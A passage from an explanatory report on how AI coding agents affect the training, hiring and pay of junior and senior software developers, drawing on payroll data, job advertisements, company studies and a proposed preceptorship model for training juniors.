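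Existing expertise may also affect what people learn from using AI. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some practising patent lawyers AI for three months, then later set all the lawyers a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them did well and more did badly. If programmers respond in the same way, AI could help some juniors catch up while holding others back, and average results would not show either effect.

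Programming teachers have begun to build assistants that leave students some of the work. *Investigating the Impact of Codio Coach* (2025) describes one for online computing courses that helps students without giving direct answers. With the rainfall program, such an assistant might ask what happens if the user enters 4 and then -2. The student would still have to notice that the check is in the wrong loop.

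AI tutors can also teach parts of software development other than coding. In *From Domain Understanding to Design Readiness*, Wlodarski (2026) reports that 29 master's students used a customised version of ChatGPT to learn the basics of cryptocurrency finance and domain-driven design, a method of modelling software on the field it serves. Wlodarski rated 60 of the tutor's roughly 174 answers. Such ratings can measure a tutor's accuracy, but researchers would have to test students without the tutor's help to find out whether it made them better designers.

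### Training juniors on real work

At many companies, juniors have learned by fixing simple bugs and making small changes, and agents can now do much of this work. A similar change happened in surgery. Yao cites Beane (2019), which found that surgical robots put the expert in control of the operation, so trainees took less part and the usual ways of learning stopped working.

Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, two senior engineers at Microsoft, want companies to replace this lost practice deliberately. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* (2026), they propose borrowing preceptorship from nursing, where an experienced nurse helps newly qualified ones learn on the job. Each senior developer, or preceptor, would train three to five juniors on a real product for at least a year. Juniors would help to instruct AI agents and to debug and review the agents' code. Preceptors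 would explain their judgements and could read the juniors' chats with the AI to find misunderstandings.

One of their examples is a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. An agent tried to fix it by making the program pause. The pause could stop the fault from appearing in tests without removing it, and a junior might accept the fix. A preceptor could ask the junior what would happen if one of the processes took longer than the pause.

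Russinovich and Hanselman also want coding assistants to have a mode for juniors in which the assistant asks questions before it writes code. Anthropic notes that its Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT already have learning modes. A junior with a deadline can leave such a mode off, which may be why the proposal also relies on human preceptors.

Their case depends partly on the claim that agents multiply seniors' output but slow juniors down. The evidence is mixed. At Microsoft itself, Copilot seemed to help newer employees more, although it was a completion assistant rather than an agent. But juniors could need training even if AI made them faster, because Shen and Tamkin's participants learned less with AI even though it didn't slow them down.

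### What training costs, and whether it works

Russinovich and Hanselman accept that juniors will reduce a team's capacity at first. They say companies often have about ten juniors for each technical lead, which would mean six leads for 60 juniors. With three to five juniors per preceptor, the same company would need 12 to 20 preceptors. A preceptor who spent three hours a week with each of four juniors would use 30% of a 40-hour week. The company would also pay for the juniors' salaries and their use of AI, and the proposal assumes a practically unlimited budget for AI.

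LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026) reports that the two engineers expect companies to find preceptorships hard to adopt because they would slow development. Hospitals accept the expense partly because preceptorships help them keep nurses who are costly to replace.

A single software company has little incentive to train developers because a competitor can hire them away with better pay, according to the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink, cited in *AI coding tools broke the engineering career ladder* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Juniors used to offset some of the cost of their training by doing routine work, but agents have made that work less valuable. A company has more incentive to teach knowledge that is useful mainly to itself. If Tom learns why the hospital software stores bookings as it does, his employer benefits more than a competitor would, whereas his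 general debugging skill is about as useful elsewhere.

Hanselman says in Heavybit's *Ep. #8, The AI Preceptorship Model with Scott Hanselman* that companies which don't train juniors will have to compete for other companies' seniors and pay more for them. This is a good argument for the industry as a whole to train people, but each company would still prefer its competitors to pay for the training. Companies are already hiring fewer juniors, so the problem may grow.

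Russinovich and Hanselman's article reports no trial of their proposal, but Microsoft has since begun putting it into practice with Carnegie Mellon University. *Microsoft and CMU Team Up To Train Early Career Software Engineers* (Williams, 2026) describes a programme in which selected juniors work with preceptors at Microsoft and can take online university courses, including one on building machine learning systems. The first courses were under way in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether participants become better developers.

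A fair test would have to compare juniors in the programme with similar juniors who did not take part, preferably chosen at random, and give both groups tasks without AI. A third group that got the same amount of a senior's time without the formal programme would be especially useful, because many juniors would benefit from three hours a week with an expert even without one.

### Do developers still need these skills?

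Programmers have often worried that new tools would make people less skilled. Hanselman recalls older colleagues saying that the language C would rot his brain. People later said the same about editors that coloured and completed code, and about the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. LeadDev reports that Grady Booch, a former chief scientist at IBM, compares AI to the compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. Few developers can now write those instructions by hand, and most never need to.

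If agents are like compilers, some skills that juniors fail to learn will not matter. This is already plausible for syntax details, which Shen and Tamkin chose not to test. It may also be true of writing a counter or an Observer from memory.

But a compiler translates a complete program by fixed rules, while an agent often has to fill gaps in an incomplete request, as it did when Tom asked for weekly bookings without mentioning clock changes. Someone then has to find out what it assumed. Hanselman also argues that programming tools still "leak", meaning that details they are supposed to hide keep causing problems. As long as they do, he thinks a reasonable number of people should understand what lies underneath.

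A skill becomes unnecessary only if something else catches the mistakes it used to catch. Tests and a second agent may catch a misplaced check in a loop, but they are less likely to catch a missing rule that nobody at the hospital has written down. Debugging is a doubtful case. Agents are getting better at it, but it was also the skill in which the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind.

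Developers must also be able to learn the remaining skills without first learning the lost ones. C programmers learned to judge C code without first writing processor instructions, but they wrote a lot of C. Today's seniors learned to judge generated code after years of writing their own. Juniors who mainly direct agents will get practice at that, but the feedback may be slow. For example, Tom could approve `swap_rooms` and hear about the wrong door displays weeks later. Judging by the two participants who generated code and then asked questions about it, people may be able to learn without writing everything themselves. Nobody has tested whether this works over several years.

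Finally, people must be able to work without the tool when it fails or is unavailable. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a 2025 study that Yao cites. Losing an agent for an hour usually just delays some of a developer's work, but being unable to work without one matters more if a hospital's booking system is down and the agent can't find the cause.

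These conditions could hold for most developers but not all. A company might need only a few people who can debug without AI, just as some programmers still work on compilers. But it would have to choose and train them years in advance, before it knew how good agents would become. Training too many would waste some of their time, while a company that trained too few could not quickly fix the shortage, because the skill takes years of practice.

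## Hiring and pay of junior and senior developers since 2022

American companies have hired fewer young people for jobs like programming since 2022. AI agents can now do much of juniors' routine work, so employers have less reason to hire juniors. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, technology companies ended a hiring boom, and many developers kept working from home after the pandemic. Each of these could have reduced the hiring of juniors even without AI.

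### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records up to June 2026 to look for early effects of AI on employment. The records come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which handles the pay of more than 26 million workers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, a measure of how far language models could speed up an occupation's tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

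Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% compares young workers' employment in the exposed occupations with that in the others, and is not the share of their jobs that disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both had started with 100 young workers, the exposed occupations would now have 89, which is 19% less than the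 110 in the others. About half of the gap is therefore a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

The gap had been 15% in data up to July 2025. Most of it came from companies hiring fewer young people. Young workers who already had jobs did not leave or lose them much more often than before.

The 19% covers many occupations besides programming. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. That figure compares young developers with their own peak, so it is measured differently from the 19%. The researchers' lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates the charts every month. In July 2026, they still showed a large decline for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older. The pattern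 was similar for customer service workers. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, employment trends varied little by age.

Age is only a rough guide to who is junior. Most 23-year-old developers are juniors, but someone who retrains at 35 is also a junior and would be counted as experienced in the payroll data.

The monthly charts also include only companies that have been with ADP for five years, so they leave out start-ups founded since 2022. If young developers had moved to those start-ups, some of the job losses in the charts would actually be changes of employer. In the paper, the gap remained when the researchers included companies that had joined or left ADP's records.

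Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before people used generative AI widely. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. It also shrinks when they adjust for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a poor job market for young graduates in general. But AI may be one reason that market is poor, in which case adjusting for education would hide some of AI's effect.

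### Codified and tacit knowledge

The August 2026 revision adds some evidence on why experience might protect workers. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI reproduces written knowledge well but has more difficulty with unwritten knowledge.

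Some of the evidence on programming fits this explanation. Models can reproduce published design patterns, but they lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers in METR's study had of their own projects.

However, the payroll study classifies whole occupations, and software development uses both kinds of knowledge. The contrast is also between young workers in one kind of occupation and experienced workers in another, so experience and occupation both differ. A simpler reason seniors might be safer, at least for now, is that a company that wants fewer staff can stop recruiting. This is easier than dismissing people, and it affects beginners first, regardless of what workers know.

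Young workers' employment fell mostly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising where people more often work on a task together with AI. A developer who switches from a completion assistant to a coding agent moves towards handing over whole tasks. If the same pattern holds within programming, agents should reduce the hiring of juniors more than completion assistants did.

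### What job advertisements ask for and offer

Payroll records show who has a job, while job advertisements show whom employers are looking for. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, reports on a study of tens of millions of advertisements by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that promotes computing education. The ratio, the gap and the percentage changes below follow from its figures for software developers:

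| | Early 2022 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% | -27% |
| Advertisements asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% | +49% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | $95,000 | $114,000 | +20% |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 | +26% |
| Senior pay divided by entry-level pay | 1.44 | 1.52 | +5% |
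| Gap in pay | $42,000 | $59,000 | +40% |

Advertisements for the most experienced developers gained the same share of the total that advertisements for beginners lost, since all other advertisements made up 70% in both years. By early 2023, advertisements for the most experienced developers had overtaken those for beginners. ChatGPT was then only a few months old and coding agents were not yet in wide use, so something else probably started the shift.

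Total developer employment has kept growing since 2023, according to the same study, even though entry-level job advertisements have fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's release.

Job advertisements are an imperfect record of hiring. A company can ask for ten years' experience and hire someone with seven, or it can fill 20 junior posts from one advertisement or from its own interns.

Seniors' lead in pay has grown slightly, so the pay figures do not suggest that AI has made employers see juniors and seniors as more alike. Entry-level pay is about $6,000 below the roughly $120,000 it would have reached if it had risen as fast as senior pay. The early trials of code completion found signs of skill compression, which should have narrowed seniors' lead if pay followed output.

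In the invented example based on those trials, a completion assistant reduced the ratio of a senior's output to a junior's from 1.67 to 1.38. In 2022, a senior cost 1.44 times as much as a junior and, without the assistant, would have been cheaper per task. At the 2026 cost ratio of 1.52, and with the assistant, the junior would be cheaper. Yet employers moved towards seniors. They may be paying for abilities that a count of routine tasks leaves out, or they may expect an agent to do those tasks for less than either person.

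Changes in the mix of jobs could also affect the ratio. If companies stopped advertising their worst-paid junior jobs, median entry-level pay would rise without anyone getting a raise, and the table would understate how much the gap had widened. A larger share of senior jobs at rich AI companies would make the table overstate the widening, because median senior pay would rise even if most seniors' pay did not. From January 2023, employers in California and Washington also had to state pay in most job advertisements, which added many well-paid technology jobs to the figures.

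Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that companies have so far adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employ, rather than by changing base pay. But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income.

### Hiring at Anthropic

The shift has gone much further at Anthropic, whose staff use Claude heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and 17 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

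Juniors, here meaning people in the lower job levels, fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, points out that these figures are shares and that the company tripled in size within a year.

The number of juniors at Anthropic therefore probably rose. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees, and juniors fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff. If the company grew from 100 employees to 300, its technical staff would have grown from 61 to 168, and its juniors from about 13 to 24. This is approximate, since the periods don't match exactly, but it shows that a fast-growing company can employ more juniors while offering them a much smaller share of its jobs.

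In April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Most managers said they were looking for different skills, with more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on carrying out technical work and on what the study calls "technical domain expertise". That phrase seems to mean knowledge of a specialised technical field, such as making programs run faster, rather than an understanding of what a hospital or bank needs from its software, which agents often lack.

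Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has given a similar explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run many experiments, but now Claude can run them.

Supervision may be another reason. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. Hochstein's blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) highlights the study's estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. If attention is this scarce, a junior who needs regular help takes up too much of it, even if their salary is low.

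Like O'Reilly, Hochstein worries about where future seniors will come from, and he calls the decline in junior hiring "both unsurprising and depressing". He doubts that Anthropic has interviews specifically for judgement and autonomy, and suspects that it infers both from its ordinary coding and design interviews. Job titles from other companies may not show whether a candidate has these qualities, since in Jørgensen and colleagues' tests they were a poor guide even to coding skill.

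AI might not be the only cause. At a company that has tripled its staff in a year, about two thirds of employees are new, so few people know it well enough to train a beginner. Anthropic can also attract experienced people more easily than most employers. However, Wallstreetcn reports that the number of juniors grew more slowly in jobs where staff used Claude for more complex work, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

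Anthropic has taken steps to protect its existing staff, such as moving people into new roles. Wilmers and colleagues admit that none of these steps "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more than most employers.

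### Do companies that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

If AI is reducing junior hiring, that hiring should fall most at the companies that use AI. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger tested this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From 2023, the number of juniors at adopters fell compared with other companies, while the number of seniors did not. This was mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors; they did not dismiss more of them.

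Comparing companies that adopted AI with those that did not is closer to a test of AI's effect than comparing occupations, but companies choose whether to adopt. Adopters may have hired too many juniors in 2021, in which case they would have cut back on juniors even without AI. The method also does not count companies as adopters if they bought a coding assistant without advertising for an AI specialist.

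Other studies find little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official records of employment and pay for 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a review of the evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that workers who used AI did different tasks and spent their time differently, but that this had not yet changed their employment, hours or earnings. This is good evidence that AI had not harmed the average Danish worker in these jobs. However, an average over all ages could hide harm to beginners, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

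The review lists several more reasons to doubt a large effect:

- Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.
- Employment at companies that bought AI tools for their staff grew by 10% over the next two years.
- In a US Census Bureau survey, only 5% of companies said AI had affected their employment at all, and as many reported gains as losses.
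- Job advertisements for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations.

Anthropic economist Peter McCrory has also seen no significant impact of AI on the American labour market so far, according to Fortune (2026). In a March 2026 paper, he and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, though TechInformed reports that they found tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25.

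Most of these findings are totals for all ages, and the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also finds little change in the total, so they conflict less than they appear to. Unemployment figures by occupation are especially likely to miss a fall in junior hiring, because American surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A computing graduate who has never worked is therefore not counted as an unemployed software developer. Among all recent graduates, unemployment reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

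### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher borrowing costs discourage companies from hiring, especially beginners, who take longest to earn back what a company spends on them. SIEPR's review cites two studies which found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after rates rose but before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot have started the decline.

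Interest rates explain the later part of the decline less well. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. When they split occupations into two halves by sensitivity to rates, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both. The test is rough, because their interest rate data cover only broad types of occupation and do not distinguish by age. But the gap has continued to widen even though rates have passed their peak.

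Overhiring is harder to rule out for software developers. Technology companies recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022, and some may now blame AI for cutbacks that correct their own overhiring. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the Burning Glass study, accepts that this is partly true but argues that overhiring cannot explain such a large fall, or why beginners have also lost ground in jobs such as paralegal and marketing assistant.

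Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found that the gap remained when they left out technology companies and computing occupations. This is good evidence that something besides the technology boom is affecting young workers in general. But the test leaves out developers, so it is little help in estimating how much of the fall among them is due to the boom.

Figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, show that large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023 and over 50% fewer than in 2019. This means hiring had already fallen by about a third between 2019 and 2023. The end of the pandemic hiring boom can't fully explain the decline, since hiring ended up well below its level before the boom. Capable coding agents can't fully explain it either, because much of the decline came before they existed.

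The effect of overhiring should also have worn off over time, but the gap grew. Someone hired at 22 during the boom was 26 or 27 by 2026 and no longer in the youngest age group. A company that had hired too many of them might have avoided recruiting beginners for a few years, but it would have had less reason to do so each year.

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners learn more slowly when they rarely see experienced colleagues. SIEPR's review cites evidence that, after the pandemic, employers began to prefer experienced people for jobs that suit remote work, as many programming jobs do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after accounting for whether a job could be done remotely, though remote work may still have contributed.

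Their strictest test compares young workers at the same company at the same time. Suppose the hospital software company halves all its recruitment in 2023 because it can no longer borrow cheaply. The numbers of young developers and young receptionists it employs fall by the same proportion, so the test shows no gap. A gap appears only if the company cuts exposed jobs by more than other jobs. The test therefore removes the effect of a general hiring freeze, but not the effect of a company having hired too many young developers in particular.

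On this test, the decline became notable only in 2024 and reached about 16% by October 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. The timing fits AI better than a decline beginning in 2022 would, because the tools were much more capable by 2024. The August 2026 revision weakens this evidence somewhat, because the estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the researchers calculate them.

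AI therefore probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring since 2024, but not why the fall began. Nobody has reliably measured how much of the fall among software developers AI caused.

### Which tasks AI removes from a job

Even if AI is reducing junior hiring now, it need not always favour seniors. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more skill on average and fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment tends to fall. If it removes the harder tasks, more people can do the remaining work. Employment then tends to rise, but pay falls because workers are easier to replace.

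Consider a developer's job with three tasks, rated for difficulty from 1 to 10:

| Tasks that remain | Average difficulty |
|---|---|
| Correct the wording on a screen (2), write a test (4), redesign the booking system (9) | 5 |
| Write a test, redesign the booking system | 6.5 |
| Correct the wording on a screen, write a test | 3 |

This job suits someone more like Ines if the agent only corrects wording, and someone more like Tom if it only redesigns systems.

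Autor and Thompson tested the idea on four decades of American data. Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. For accounting clerks, this was the easier part of the job, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. For inventory clerks, it was the harder part, and their pay fell while their numbers rose.

Job advertisements for developers look more like the accounting clerks' case, since employers want more experience and pay more for it. Total employment has grown rather than fallen, but Autor and Thompson treat the amount of work available as a separate influence on employment. Cheaper software could create enough new demand for employment to grow even though fewer people qualify.

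Agents also take over hard tasks. They can now translate a large program into another language or plan a series of experiments, which used to require experienced people. If agents become reliable at design but someone still has to ask hospital staff what they want, the remaining work might suit a beginner with domain expertise better than a senior without it. Seniors' lead in pay could then shrink. The model allows for both outcomes but cannot predict which tasks agents will take over next.

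### How fewer juniors become fewer seniors

A fall in junior hiring reduces the number of seniors only after a delay. Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year. After six years, 60 have become seniors and 40 have left for different work. Each senior stays for 20 years, so the industry has 1,200 seniors, with 60 joining and 60 leaving every year.

In 2026, companies cut junior hiring by 30%, about as much as the number of entry-level advertisements has fallen since ChatGPT's release. They now hire 70 juniors a year, of whom 42 will become seniors:

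| Year | Juniors hired | New seniors | Seniors who leave | Total seniors at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 2026 to 2031 (each year) | 70 | 60 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 2032 | 70 | 42 | 60 | 1,182 |
| 2036 | 70 | 42 | 60 | 1,110 |
| 2041 | 70 | 42 | 60 | 1,020 |

For six years, companies save money on juniors and have as many seniors as before. If they notice the first small shortage in 2032 and immediately go back to hiring 100 juniors, the number of seniors still falls until 2037, because the small groups hired from 2026 to 2031 are only then becoming seniors. The number reaches 1,092, which is 9% below the starting level, and does not begin to recover until those groups retire in the 2050s.

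The shortage would matter less if companies needed fewer seniors. If agents let each senior do 10% more work, 1,092 seniors could do as much as 1,200 do now. Companies could also train juniors faster, persuade seniors to retire later, or keep more of the juniors they hire. If they hired 70 juniors a year, 86% of them would have to become seniors, instead of 60%, to prevent any shortage. But if cheaper software increases the demand for people who can specify and check it, the industry would need more seniors while their number was falling.

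The recent rise in senior pay isn't a sign of this shortage. A junior hired in 2023 would have only about three years' experience by now, too little for a job that asks for ten. The experienced developers whom employers are competing harder for today started before the decline, so any shortage it causes will come later.
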